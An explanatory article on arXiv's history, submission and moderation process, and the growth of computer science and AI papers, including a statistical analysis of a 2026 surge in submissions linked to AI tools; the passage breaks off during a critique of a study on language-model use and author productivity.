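# Computer science on arXiv and the preprint-first culture of AI research

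## What is arXiv, and how does a paper get its category?

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online repository of research papers. It holds more than three million of them in eight fields: physics, mathematics, computer science, statistics, electrical engineering and systems science, economics, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. Its staple is the preprint, a paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review. In peer review, other specialists read a manuscript and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it, which at a journal can take months. Many authors do both: they post the manuscript on arXiv, where colleagues can read it within days, and send the same text off for review. Others post only after a journal has said yes.

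arXiv grew out of an email list. In 1989 Joanne Cohn, a string theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, started sending unpublished manuscripts to colleagues (Physics Today, 2026). Paul Ginsparg, another theoretical physicist, suggested to Cohn that software could run the list. She told him to try it, and in 1991 he set it up on a computer under a desk at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A web version followed two years later. According to arXiv's *Computer Science* page, the computer science archive dates from January 1993. Ginsparg took the server to Cornell University in 2001. The university library housed it until 2019, when it moved to Cornell's computing college and then to Cornell Tech, the university's engineering campus in New York City.

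By then arXiv had outgrown the arrangement. Monthly submissions rose from around 3,000 in 2001 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,000 for October. Expenses in fiscal year 2025 were about $6.7 million, and Cornell Tech covered a deficit of $297,000. Cornell Tech's dean, Greg Morrisett, told Physics Today that the campus would not have the money to keep doing so, and that some organisations in Europe and Asia might hesitate to send a cheque to an American university and hope it reached arXiv. On 1 July 2026 arXiv became an independent nonprofit with its own board and, from August, its own chief executive. The preprint servers for biology and medicine, bioRxiv and medRxiv, had left their parent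 laboratory for a new nonprofit the year before, for similar reasons (Science, 2026).

### From account to announcement

Posting a paper on arXiv is free, but only registered authors can submit, and arXiv expects them to submit their own work. Authors choose a category when they start a submission. arXiv divides its fields into well over a hundred subject classes, each with a short code, such as cs.LG for machine learning within computer science. Every paper has exactly one primary category, under which arXiv files it. It may also have cross-lists, which are other categories where it appears.

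A newcomer to a category needs an endorsement, which is approval from an established author in that area. arXiv emails the newcomer a request to forward, and a student would naturally send it to their thesis advisor. An endorser must have posted a certain number of papers in the area between three months and five years ago. arXiv asks endorsers to check that the paper suits the subject area and that its author knows the basic facts of the field. They do not have to read the paper in detail or decide whether it is correct. Some accounts skip this step. According to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv may automatically endorse a mathematics author who has an institutional email address and has claimed ownership of a paper that a co-author submitted. Before January 2026, the address alone could be enough.

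The student then uploads the files. arXiv prefers the paper's source code in TeX or LaTeX, the typesetting languages that mathematicians and computer scientists use, and compiles the PDF itself. It refuses scanned pages and papers with missing figures. The student enters a title and abstract and, under the *Submission Guidelines*, grants arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute the work. A draft left untouched for 14 days expires. When the student submits the paper, arXiv records a date stamp, which can help settle who had an idea first.

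The paper now goes through automated and human checks. If these find no problems, its status changes to "submitted" and it joins the queue for announcement. Otherwise it goes "on hold", where it may stay for several days, according to *Submission Status*. A hold is not a verdict on the paper. In *Why is my submission on Hold?*, arXiv's user support attributes holds either to a technical fault, such as broken references or a PDF without machine-readable text, or to a delay in moderation.

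arXiv's moderators check that a submission is on topic and of scholarly value, and at this stage the student can lose control of the category. Moderators can change a paper's primary category and add or remove cross-lists, even after the paper is public. Authors may appeal, and some have complained loudly. The mathematical physicist John Baez (2022) described the case of Philip Helbig, an astrophysicist whose review article on the age of the universe arXiv would not accept under astrophysics and tried to move to general physics. Baez thought that arXiv usually treats bad papers this way to keep them out of its important categories, and that it had wrongly done the same to a good one. This is a critic's account of one dispute, but it shows that a paper's category can reflect a judgement of its quality as well as its subject.

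arXiv announces new papers at 20:00 US Eastern time, Sunday to Thursday, and closes each batch at 14:00 on a weekday. If nothing delays a paper, the timetable in *Availability of submissions* means that one arriving at noon on Tuesday comes out that evening, and one arriving at 15:00 on Friday comes out on Monday. Subscribers get an email listing the new papers in the categories they follow, including cross-lists, so a well-chosen cross-list brings the student's work to a second group of readers. arXiv assigns the permanent identifier, a number that begins with the year and month, only when it announces the paper, and never backdates it. If the student submits a paper in late March and it is on hold into April, it gets an April number, so monthly counts based on identifiers can differ from counts based on submission dates.

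After the paper is announced, the student can still replace it with a corrected version. arXiv shows the newest version by default and keeps every earlier one open. Under *Submission Version Availability*, the first draft, the revision after review and the final published text should all share one identifier as versions 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the title or author list has changed. A careful citation therefore includes the version number. An author cannot remove a paper entirely, because a withdrawal adds a new version with a stated reason and no text, and the earlier versions remain available. After the fifth version, arXiv stops listing replacements in its daily emails and, according to *To replace an article*, allows no more than one replacement a week.

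### The categories that carry AI work

Seven categories hold most of what a general reader would call AI research. The definitions below follow arXiv's *Category Taxonomy*.

| Code | Name | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| cs.LG | Machine Learning | All aspects of machine learning research, including robustness, explanation and fairness; also open to applications of machine learning methods |
| cs.AI | Artificial Intelligence | AI other than vision, robotics, machine learning, multiagent systems and language; includes expert systems, theorem proving, knowledge representation and planning |
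| cs.CL | Computation and Language | Natural language processing; excludes work on programming languages and formal systems that has no bearing on human language |
| cs.CV | Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition | Image processing, computer vision, pattern recognition and scene understanding |
| cs.RO | Robotics | No description beyond a pointer to a class in the subject scheme of the Association for Computing Machinery |
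| cs.NE | Neural and Evolutionary Computing | Neural networks, genetic algorithms, artificial life and adaptive behaviour |
| stat.ML | Machine Learning | Machine learning papers with a statistical or theoretical grounding; part of the statistics archive |

Some category names are misleading. By definition, cs.AI covers only what is left of artificial intelligence after its largest branches have been given their own categories. cs.LG and stat.ML are in different archives but are both named Machine Learning. The student's paper on training neural networks would fit cs.LG, cs.NE or, with enough theory, stat.ML. Cross-lists are so common partly because the definitions don't settle such cases.

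arXiv's computer science listing, *Authors and titles for March 2026* (2026), gives a concrete picture. Each entry shows the paper's categories with the primary one first. The eighteenth entry is *CARE*, a paper by Jitian Zhao and four co-authors on making evaluation with language models more reliable. Its primary category is cs.LG, and it has cross-lists to cs.AI and stat.ML. It is one paper with one identifier, yet a reader browsing any of the three categories will come across it. A tally by primary category counts it once, under cs.LG. Somebody who adds up everything that appears in each category counts it three times. Two entries further down, a study of British COVID-19 policies has cs.LG as its primary category and cross-lists to cs.AI, econometrics and statistical methodology.

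Of the first 50 papers in that listing, 39 have more than one category. Seventeen have cs.LG as their primary category. None has cs.AI as its primary category, but 30 are cross-listed to it. These papers have the lowest numbers of the month, so they are weak evidence about March as a whole. Still, they suggest that many authors use cs.AI as a general label for work that concerns AI, regardless of the written definition, and that the category's apparent size depends heavily on whether one counts cross-lists. Anyone counting computer science papers as a whole must also decide whether to include cross-lists. A paper has a CS listing if any of its categories, primary or cross-listed, belongs to computer science, so a paper with stat.ML as its primary category and a cross-list to cs.LG has one.

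Researchers who study AI as a field rely on these tags. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, based a working definition of AI research on arXiv's subject tags. The tags are useful for this because authors, who know their own work, choose them from a set that editors have fixed. But moderators can overrule authors, and authors have their own reasons for choosing one audience over another, so both affect what a definition based on the tags counts as AI research.

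### Moderation and peer review

arXiv relies on hundreds of volunteer moderators, who hold the highest degree in their field. *Volunteer Moderators* describes a typical day's work as screening 10 papers in about 10 minutes. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes out. Moderators step in only when the category seems wrong or the content does not look like scholarship, and they send authors no comments on the work.

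A peer reviewer, unlike an arXiv moderator, reads the whole paper, looks for mistakes in the argument or the experiments, weighs how much the result matters, and writes a report that the authors can answer. Peer-reviewed publication requires someone to approve the paper, whereas arXiv posts a paper unless someone objects. In one minute, a moderator can spot a course project or a robotics paper filed under databases, but can't check a proof or rerun an experiment. So if a paper is on arXiv, its author passed the endorsement rules and someone who knows the subject judged that it resembled research. arXiv disclaims anything more and leaves responsibility for the contents with the submitter.

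arXiv's moderation overlaps somewhat with peer review. Its written policy lets moderators decline a paper for lacking originality or significance, as a journal referee might. arXiv sometimes requires a journal to accept a paper before it will consider an appeal, and it now takes survey articles and position papers in computer science only after a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Under two other rules from 2026, arXiv limits how many papers an author can submit each month and may suspend authors for a year if they leave unchecked language-model output in a paper, as CERN Courier (2026) reported.

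### Conferences in place of journals

In most sciences, journals handle the peer review that follows a preprint. Authors can submit at any time, an editor picks a few referees, and the paper may go through several rounds of revision before the editor decides. Computer science also has journals, but its main outlet is the conference, and a full paper in a conference's proceedings counts as a finished publication. The leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each meet once a year and set a fixed deadline for submissions. Reviewers assess thousands of papers over the same few months, and authors usually get one chance to reply before the decision. A rejected paper has to wait for the next deadline, often at a different conference. These conferences use double-blind review, which means the organisers don't tell authors and reviewers each other's names, whereas referees at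 many journals know whose work they are reading. In the March listing, five of the first 50 papers list a place of publication, and for four of those five it is a conference.

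## How much of arXiv is computer science?

About half of the papers arXiv now receives are computer science, up from a third in 2021 and one or two percent in the mid-1990s. Today's share is either just under half or clearly over half, depending on how one counts cross-lists.

arXiv publishes yearly counts for its computer science (CS) archive, in two parts: "articles", which have a CS primary category, and "cross-lists" from other fields. These counts include no paper twice. *Article statistics for 1995* gives 254 articles and 3 cross-lists for the whole year. *Article statistics for 2025* gives 136,823 and 15,395.

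To turn such counts into shares, one also needs the number of papers in all fields. The table does this for selected periods.

| Period | CS articles | Cross-lists to CS | CS share, primary only | CS share, any CS listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 254 | 3 | about 1–2% | about 1–2% |
| 1998 | 317 | 51 | about 1–2% | about 1–2% |
| 2011 | 7,886 | 1,912 | about 10% | about 13% |
| 2018 | 38,163 | 5,799 | about 27% | about 31% |
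| 2021 | 60,989 | – | 33.6% | – |
| 2022 | 70,084 | 11,907 | about 37% | about 44% |
| 2025 | 136,823 | 15,395 | about 48% | about 53% |
| October 2025 | 13,732 | 1,507 | 49.6% | 55.0% |
| September 2026 | – | – | – | 50.0% |

The shares marked "about" rest on estimated totals. The estimates for 2022 and 2025 start from the 208,493 new submissions reported in arXiv's *Annual Report 2023* and apply yearly growth rates from *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (2026), an analysis of arXiv's submission record by Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London. Contaldi's rates cover January to September of each year, and applying them to whole years gives about 187,000 submissions in 2022 and 287,000 in 2025. The older estimates work back from the 2021 total of 181,630, assuming growth of 9% a year to reach 2011 and 2018 and 10% a year to reach the 1990s, both long-run averages from the same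 paper. The recent shares could be wrong by a percentage point or so, and those for the 1990s are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

The CS archive was tiny for its first decade. *Article statistics for 1998* shows 317 articles for the year, 129 of them in September. The monthly figures in *Article statistics for 2004* add up to only 606 for the first nine months of that year. High-energy physics, the field for which Ginsparg built the server, was then receiving about 8,800 papers a year. CS began to climb in 2007 and passed high-energy physics in 2012. Physics as a whole, which also includes astrophysics, condensed matter and several smaller archives, fell below half of new submissions for the first time in 2017.

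In 2021 physics was the largest field, with 37.4% of submissions, followed by CS with 33.6% and mathematics with 19.6%. The remaining 9.5% or so was in electrical engineering, statistics, biology, economics and finance. That year's breakdown adds up exactly to the total, so it counts each paper once and excludes cross-lists. *Article statistics for 2022* reports 70,084 CS articles, more than the roughly 67,800 physics papers of 2021, so CS probably became the largest field in 2022 or very soon after. Three years later its yearly count had almost doubled.

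### A worked example

October 2025 shows how much the definition matters. arXiv received 27,692 submissions that month, and 13,732 articles had a CS primary category:

13,732 ÷ 27,692 = 49.6%

Another 1,507 papers belonged primarily to other fields but had a CS cross-list. Adding them gives every paper with a CS listing:

(13,732 + 1,507) ÷ 27,692 = 55.0%

So CS made up either just under half of arXiv or 55.0% of it, in the same month and from the same records. Both figures are correct. The lower one is better for showing how arXiv's papers divide among fields, because the shares of all fields then add up to 100%. The higher one is better for estimating how many papers a computer scientist might come across while browsing, or how far CS methods have spread. It is not comparable with the 33.6% for 2021, which counts primary categories only, and comparing them would overstate the rise by more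 than five points.

Cross-lists have fallen relative to CS's own output, from 24 for every 100 CS articles in 2011 to 11 in 2025. The gap between the two definitions has still widened in percentage points, because CS is so much larger.

CS's share of new papers is also very different from its share of the whole collection. At the end of 2021, CS was receiving far more papers each year than mathematics, but it made up only 16.3% of everything arXiv had ever received, compared with 22.0% for mathematics. The makeup of the collection changes slowly, though faster than it used to. By 12 March 2026, the running total in *Monthly Submissions* was 2,980,812, and about a third of those submissions had arrived after 2021.

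### Has the share begun to fall?

Contaldi found that 19,618 of 39,267 papers for September 2026, or 50.0%, had a CS listing. Papers without one outnumbered them by 31. The CS share appears to have fallen five points from 55.0% in October 2025. Some of the drop is probably real, but the two figures come from different methods and months.

The October count comes from arXiv's monthly listings, which group papers by identifier and therefore by announcement date. Contaldi instead queried arXiv's records through its programming interface (API) and sorted papers by submission date. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, retrieved the data and carried out the analysis under Contaldi's direction. The blogger fi-le (2026) encountered this difference in dates while trying to measure arXiv's delays, because the search tool shows when an author submitted a paper but not when arXiv announced it.

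The worked example also mixes the two kinds of date, because its numerator comes from the listings and its denominator from arXiv's count of submissions received. October 2025 had 23 weekdays and about 600 CS articles per weekday. If the month gained an extra weekday's CS articles from September's queue and lost none to November, the share would rise by about two percentage points. In practice, papers cross both ends of the month and most of the error cancels, but monthly shares are still too imprecise for a decimal place to mean much.

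Some categories also have two names. Numerical analysis is both math.NA and cs.NA, and systems and control is both eess.SY and cs.SY. The API indexes such papers under the mathematics or engineering name only, so Contaldi's CS count leaves them out unless they have another CS category, as about a fifth of numerical analysis papers do. If arXiv's listings count the omitted papers as CS cross-lists, the change of method alone would explain part of the fall from 55% to 50%.

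The total for September is slightly uncertain too. arXiv's own figure is 40,363, about 1,100 more than the API returned. Contaldi attributes such differences to withdrawals and reclassification. CS's share would be 51.3% if all of the missing papers were CS and 48.6% if none were.

October also makes CS look larger than it usually is. It was the busiest month of 2025 for CS, with 13,732 articles, compared with 8,432 in January. Times Higher Education reported that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, but that figure covers all fields, so it can't be compared directly with the CS count.

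Comparing growth rates within one set of counts is a better test. Contaldi found 33.0% more papers with a CS listing in January to September 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and 27.6% more papers without one. CS therefore grew faster than the rest of arXiv over the nine months as a whole. At those rates, a field that started at half of arXiv would end up at 51%. If CS's share did slip, it must have done so late in the period.

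CS kept growing, but its share seems to have slipped because mathematics suddenly grew much faster. Excluding papers also listed in CS, mathematics grew about 15% year on year until February 2026, then 46% in June and July, 79% in August and 108% in September. The number of these papers rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, which was 62% of the increase outside CS. If mathematics had stayed at its 2025 level, CS would have made up 56% of the September 2026 total. One or two months are too few to establish a trend.

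### Which parts of computer science grew?

Since about 2015, most of the growth in CS has come from computer vision (cs.CV), machine learning (cs.LG) and language (cs.CL). All three grew even in 2021, when total arXiv submissions rose by only about 2% and many smaller CS categories shrank. For later years, Contaldi gives separate figures, which include cross-lists, for cs.LG, cs.CL and cs.AI, but not for cs.CV.

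| Category | Papers, September 2026 | Share of all papers with a CS listing | Trend per year, January 2022 to November 2025 | Growth, January–September 2025 | Growth, January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cs.AI | 6,008 | 31% | 46.6% | 40.5% | 42.7% |
| cs.LG | 5,730 | 29% | 17.7% | 20.0% | 25.3% |
| cs.CL | 2,880 | 15% | 44.1% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| All CS | 19,618 | 100% | 24.2% | 23.9% | 33.0% |

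Extrapolating back from September 2026 at these growth rates suggests that in 2024 cs.LG appeared on roughly 32% of CS papers, cs.AI on 25% and cs.CL on 17%. In September 2025, cs.LG still had more papers than cs.AI, about 4,600 to 4,200, but cs.AI overtook it during the following year. Language research boomed earlier, and although its fitted growth rate is 44% a year, by 2025 it was growing more slowly than CS as a whole.

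cs.LG, the category most people would associate with the AI boom, has grown more slowly than CS as a whole since 2022. It began the period much larger than cs.AI, so even a lower growth rate meant a great many additional papers. A category's growth also depends on how authors label their papers. If people who used to label a paper cs.LG and cs.CL now add cs.AI, then cs.AI grows without any change in the research. Contaldi's totals can't be used to distinguish this kind of growth from an increase in research.

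The counts for cs.AI, cs.LG and cs.CL add up to 14,618, but that sum counts a paper in both cs.LG and cs.AI twice, so it can't be used to calculate exactly how many CS papers had none of the three labels. The number is between 5,000, or about a quarter of CS papers, if no paper had more than one of the labels, and 13,610, or 69%, if the categories overlapped as much as possible. These remaining papers are in computer vision, robotics, security, software engineering, theory and all other CS fields. Since cs.LG and cs.CL both grew more slowly than CS in 2026, cs.AI and the remaining papers probably accounted for more than their proportionate share of the year's growth.

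### Did cs.AI grow twofold or sixfold?

Boboris, announcing arXiv's new submission limit in October 2026, singled out the artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, for its growth. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, described a chart in the announcement that showed submissions to cs.AI rising more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. Avasthi (2026), in a blog post critical of the limit, also reported more than sixfold growth in cs.AI over the two years to September.

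Contaldi's counts give a far smaller figure. The category grew by 40.5% and then by 42.7%, so it almost exactly doubled (1.405 × 1.427 ≈ 2.005).

The two figures cannot describe the same quantity. If cs.AI doubled to reach 6,008 papers in September 2026, it had about 3,000 in September 2024. Six times that would be about 18,000, so nearly all of the 19,618 CS papers submitted that month would have needed a cs.AI label.

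Perhaps arXiv's chart counts only papers with cs.AI as their primary category. If so, the count rose sixfold to at most 6,008, so it started at no more than about 1,000. That would be at most a third of the papers listed in cs.AI in 2024, which is plausible because many authors use cs.AI as a secondary category. Authors would also have had to start choosing it as their primary category in much greater numbers.

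The chart could also count submissions before moderators refuse some and move others to a different category. The API returns only papers that arXiv has announced, under their final categories. Boboris's post was about the burden on moderators, for which total submissions would be the relevant count. If weak papers go disproportionately to cs.AI, submissions to the category could have grown much faster than announced papers.

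A difference in the period covered is a less likely explanation, because 闻乐 and Avasthi both put the starting point in 2024. At 46.6% a year, a category takes between four and five years to grow sixfold, so Contaldi's series would show about that much growth if the comparison ran from early 2022 to September 2026.

Neither of their descriptions makes clear which papers the chart includes. The best explanation seems to be that it counts papers by primary category, before moderation, or some mixture of the two, in which case both figures would be correct. A doubling is the better estimate of growth in the number of papers that readers can find under cs.AI. The sixfold figure may be a fair guide to the workload of the category's moderators.

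On Contaldi's growth rates, the number of papers with a CS listing rose by about 65% in two years. Gault (2026) mistakenly applied the sixfold growth of cs.AI to all of CS, writing for 404 Media that submissions "have sextupled in the computer science category". Sixfold growth to 19,618 would mean that CS had only about 3,270 papers in September 2024, fewer than the 3,309 that *Article statistics for 2019* shows for March 2019 even without cross-lists. The two are easy to confuse because the code "cs.AI" begins with the abbreviation for computer science.

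### Does a bigger share mean more research?

The number of arXiv papers in a field depends on how much research the field produces and how much of it researchers post there. arXiv has cautioned that its submission numbers measure how much of their work communities deposit on the site and are not absolute measures of research output. It also warns on its *Usage Statistics* page that the counting method affects the charts.

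High-energy physics submissions to arXiv levelled off in the late 1990s, which suggests that practically everyone in the field was already posting all their papers there. After that, changes in the number of submissions were a fair sign of changes in the field's output. Submissions rose briefly in 2011, for example, when physicists rushed to explain an apparent sighting of particles travelling faster than light. Mathematicians were still adopting arXiv, and their submissions grew quickly from 2002 as more of them began using it. That growth doesn't necessarily mean they were producing more research.

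The CS count rose from 7,886 in 2011 to 38,163 in 2018, partly because the field grew and partly because computer scientists who would previously have published only in conference proceedings also began posting to arXiv. The totals do not separate these two causes. Separating them would require knowing what fraction of published CS papers also appeared on arXiv in each year. The same problem affects comparisons between fields. A discipline whose authors post half their papers will look half its real size next to one whose authors post them all.

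The boundaries between categories also change. Condensed matter physics grew more slowly from 2004 to 2007 partly because biologically minded authors moved to the new quantitative biology archive. In 2017 a new category for applied physics drew papers away from an older one. Machine learning has had no comparable break, but its papers are divided between computer science and statistics. A theoretical paper on learning algorithms counts toward the CS total if its primary category is cs.LG and toward the statistics total if it is stat.ML.

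arXiv's rules can change a count too. Its restriction on survey articles and position papers, in force since the end of October 2025, applies only to CS and keeps some papers out of the CS total. But it took effect many months before the CS share seems to have slipped, so it is an unlikely cause of that fall.

Finally, the new-submission totals count a four-page note the same as a ten-year project, and authors who split one study into three papers add three. arXiv told submitters in October 2026 that it was seeing more of this splitting, according to Gault. The totals also leave out revisions, which are a large part of arXiv's traffic. According to the *Annual Report 2023*, staff received 690 to 1,035 new papers for each day's announcement that year and handled another 450 to 1,000 replacements, added cross-lists and similar requests.

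## What is driving the growth in submissions?

Submissions may be growing because researchers are writing more papers about AI, or because they are using AI to write more papers in every field. Boboris gave the second explanation when announcing arXiv's submission limit, saying that AI tools make parts of research faster and easier. Contaldi's analysis suggests that the two explanations fit different periods. From 2022 to late 2025, the extra growth came from computer science, where AI research was booming. Since early 2026, submissions have also surged in fields that have little to do with AI, especially mathematics. That surge began soon after companies released AI agents, which can work through a long task with little supervision.

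### Finding the breaks

For three decades arXiv's monthly total grew by about 9% a year. Steady percentage growth makes a straight line on a graph of the logarithm of the count, so a change in the growth rate appears as a bend. Contaldi fitted such a line to the monthly totals from January 2010 onwards:

ln N(t) = a + b·t + Σ cⱼ·(t − τⱼ)₊ + s(m) + w·ln(W / 21.75) + ε(t)

N(t) is the number of papers submitted in month t, with time in years. The constants a and b set the level and the initial slope. Each τⱼ is a break, a date when the growth rate changes. The term (t − τⱼ)₊ is zero before the break and afterwards equals the number of years since it, so cⱼ is the change in slope. The term s(m) is a separate adjustment for each calendar month, which accounts for summer lulls and conference deadlines. W is the number of weekdays in the month, and 21.75 is its average. The term ε(t) is the variation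 that the other terms don't explain.

Contaldi set two breaks in advance, at April 2020 and April 2021, to absorb the rise in submissions during the pandemic and the correction that followed. For later breaks, a program tried every month in turn and scored each fit by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n·ln(RSS / n) + p·ln(n)

Here n is the number of months, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and p is the number of parameters. A lower score is better. Extra breaks always shrink the errors, but each extra parameter adds ln(n) to the score, about 5.3 for 201 months, so a break improves the score only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty for its added parameters. The search does not use the release dates of ChatGPT or any other product. Contaldi compared the breaks with those dates only afterwards.

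Adding one break after the pandemic lowered the score by 83, and adding a second lowered it by another 41. The best pair of dates was mid-2022 and some point between December 2025 and February 2026. Neighbouring months tend to fall on the same side of the line, so they carry less information than independent months would. Adjusting for this reduces the two improvements to 52 and 25, which are still large. The second break also remains when the record month of September 2026 is excluded. Adding a third break anywhere between January 2023 and November 2025 made the score worse.

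The 2022 break is less certain because it coincides with the end of the slump that followed the pandemic, and Contaldi could not separate the two. It came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have started it.

### The boom in computer science, 2022 to 2025

Contaldi then split the papers by field, counting a paper as outside CS only if it had no CS listing, so that machine learning papers filed under statistics would not inflate the comparison group. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the number of papers with a CS listing grew by 24% a year. The number of other papers grew by 8% a year, close to arXiv's long-run rate, so the acceleration in those years came entirely from CS.

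Machine learning was expanding well before then, and not only on arXiv. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched the bibliographic database OpenAlex for 255 machine learning techniques and found 4.9 million publications that named at least one in the title or abstract. The number of these publications grew steadily from 1990 until about 2015 and exponentially after that. OpenAlex covers journals and conference proceedings as well as preprints, so the growth isn't due only to computer scientists adopting arXiv.

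Some of the 24% could still reflect help from AI, because computer scientists started using language models early. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) describes rapid adoption in engineering and computer science in 2023, whereas psychology showed no significant change until 2024. Submission counts alone can't distinguish an increase in AI research from faster writing by AI researchers. The best evidence that chatbots had only a modest effect is that other fields kept growing at 8% a year as their authors also began using them.

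### The surge of 2026

To measure the second break, Contaldi extended each field's 2022–2025 trend and calculated how far submissions from December 2025 to September 2026 lay above it. The table shows this excess, its size relative to its uncertainty (z), and the month in which a single break best fits each series. Except in the four CS rows, the counts exclude papers listed under CS.

| Group | Excess over trend | z | Best single break |
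|---|---|---|---|
| All papers with a CS listing | 5.5% | 2.6 | March 2026 (weak) |
| cs.LG | 5.5% | 2.6 | June 2026 (weak) |
| cs.AI | −4.9% | −1.7 | none of note |
| cs.CL | −21.0% | −2.9 | February 2024 |
| All papers without a CS listing | 17.1% | 16.2 | February 2026 |
| Mathematics | 26.5% | 21.0 | March 2026 |
| Statistics | 26.1% | 9.6 | May 2025 |
| Quantum physics | 17.7% | 12.2 | September 2025 |
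| Economics and finance | 17.2% | 6.0 | December 2024 |
| Particle physics, theory | 14.5% | 8.3 | December 2025 |
| Particle physics, experiment | 14.6% | 3.4 | March 2023 |
| Condensed matter | 12.3% | 9.9 | November 2025 |
| Astrophysics | 8.8% | 5.3 | September 2024 |
| Quantitative biology | −12.0% | −4.4 | September 2025 (weak) |

cs.AI still grew by 43% in 2026, but it shows no excess because that growth was slightly below its very steep trend. Contaldi's summary, that the second break is absent from the AI categories, is accurate for cs.AI and cs.CL but fits cs.LG less well, because cs.LG has the same small excess as CS as a whole.

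CS still added more papers than all other fields combined. Between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, papers with a CS listing rose by 33%, or roughly 35,000, while papers without one rose by 28,041. Most of the CS increase, however, continued the existing trend. Applying the excesses in the table to these totals suggests that about 19,000 papers outside CS were above trend, compared with about 7,000 in CS, so most of the acceleration was outside CS.

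The fields with the largest excesses tend to be those where a researcher can do all the work at a desk. The same pattern appears within mathematics. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of papers grew by a factor of 2.9 in differential geometry and about 2.4 in number theory, but by 1.6 in numerical analysis and optimisation, the most computational branches.

Particle physics is a closer comparison because its theorists and experimenters share conferences and funders. Growth in theory papers rose from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers slowed from 13.8% to 10.6%. Despite this difference, both groups are about 15% above trend, but the experimental excess is much less certain because the trend is nearly flat and is fitted to noisy data.

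The dates in the table do not fully fit the account of a single surge in early 2026. Submissions in statistics, economics and astrophysics began to grow faster between late 2024 and mid-2025, before the agents Contaldi refers to appeared. Something else must have started the rise in those fields, even if agents added to it later.

### More authors, or more papers from each?

To find out why mathematics submissions had doubled in a year, Contaldi retrieved the author lists of all 3,945 non-CS mathematics papers from September 2025 and all 8,203 from September 2026. The number of papers P equals the number of distinct authors A, times the average number of papers per author n, divided by the average number of authors per paper a:

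P = A × n ÷ a

The division is necessary because a paper with two authors appears on two people's lists. Taking logarithms turns the factors into amounts that add up:

| | September 2025 | September 2026 | Ratio | Share of log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct authors | 8,267 | 13,536 | 1.64 | 67% |
| Papers per author | 1.11 | 1.27 | 1.14 | 18% |
| Authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 | 0.90 | 15% |

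The logarithm of the overall ratio, 2.08, is 0.73, and the logarithm of 1.64 is 0.49, which is 67% of 0.73. Contaldi therefore attributes two-thirds of the increase to a larger number of authors.

The formula can show more authors even when no new people have joined, because it counts authors by month and most mathematicians post nothing in a given month. If they start finishing papers twice as fast, the main effect is that more of them post in any one month, which raises the author count.

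A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If a fixed pool of 43,000 mathematicians each put their name to about 2.5 papers a year, at random times, about 8,270 of them would appear in an average month, with 1.11 papers each, as in September 2025. If they all became 87% more productive, matching the growth in total author credits, about 14,200 would appear, with 1.21 papers each. The actual figures for September 2026 were 13,536 and 1.27. Contaldi's data are therefore compatible with either many new authors or none.

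The evidence counts against the idea that a few prolific people caused the surge. The number of authors with more than five mathematics papers in September rose from 3 to 53, but more than three-quarters of the papers in September 2026 had no author with three or more that month. The record October total that Times Higher Education reported also came after the limit on prolific submitters took effect.

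The faster growth of single-author papers is a better clue to the cause. In mathematics, they rose from 1,142 in September 2025 (29% of the total) to 3,049 a year later (37%). Over the first nine months of 2026, they increased by 70%, compared with 33% for papers with several authors. The year before, single-author papers had grown by only 8%. In condensed matter physics, where few people publish alone, single-author papers rose by 71% and the rest by 13%. Quantitative biology shrank overall, but its single-author papers rose by 44% while its multi-author papers fell by 9%.

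Contaldi used experimental particle physics as a control because its papers mostly report measurements by large collaborations, which an AI agent can't replace. Solo papers made up 23.6% of that field's output up to November 2025 and 22.8% afterwards, so their share did not rise. The control is noisy because the field produces only about 200 papers a month. Its solo papers fell by 11% in 2025 and rose by 28% in 2026, when multi-author papers rose by only 6%. But over both years, solo papers grew by 13% and multi-author papers by 30%.

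### Do authors write more once they use language models?

To find out whether individual researchers became more productive, which monthly totals can't show, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), including arXiv's founder, Ginsparg, tracked authors on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, a social science repository, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They built a detector by having GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and comparing the word frequencies of the two versions, then ran it on abstracts posted up to June 2024. They treated an author as having adopted language models from the month of their first flagged abstract, and compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts. They excluded the core AI categories to keep the boom in AI research from affecting the result.

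Output by adopters of language models rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to non-adopters. The rise ranged from 24% for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. This pattern fits the idea that language models help most with writing in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues did not claim that the models caused the increase.

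Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected to the way the study dated adoption. Suppose a detector flags papers purely at random, each with probability p. The chance that it flags at least one of an author's n papers in a month is

q(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, the chance of at least one flagged paper is 10% in a month with one paper and 41% in a month with five, so authors tend to "adopt" in busy months. The month just before adoption, which serves as the baseline, tends to be quiet because by definition it contains no flagged paper. If an author's monthly output varies at random around an average μ (a Poisson distribution), its expected value in the baseline month is only μ(1 − p). Output in later months returns to μ and appears to have risen by a factor of 1/(1 − p). That is an 11% rise for p = 0.1 and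 43% for p = 0.3, even though the author's average output has not changed.

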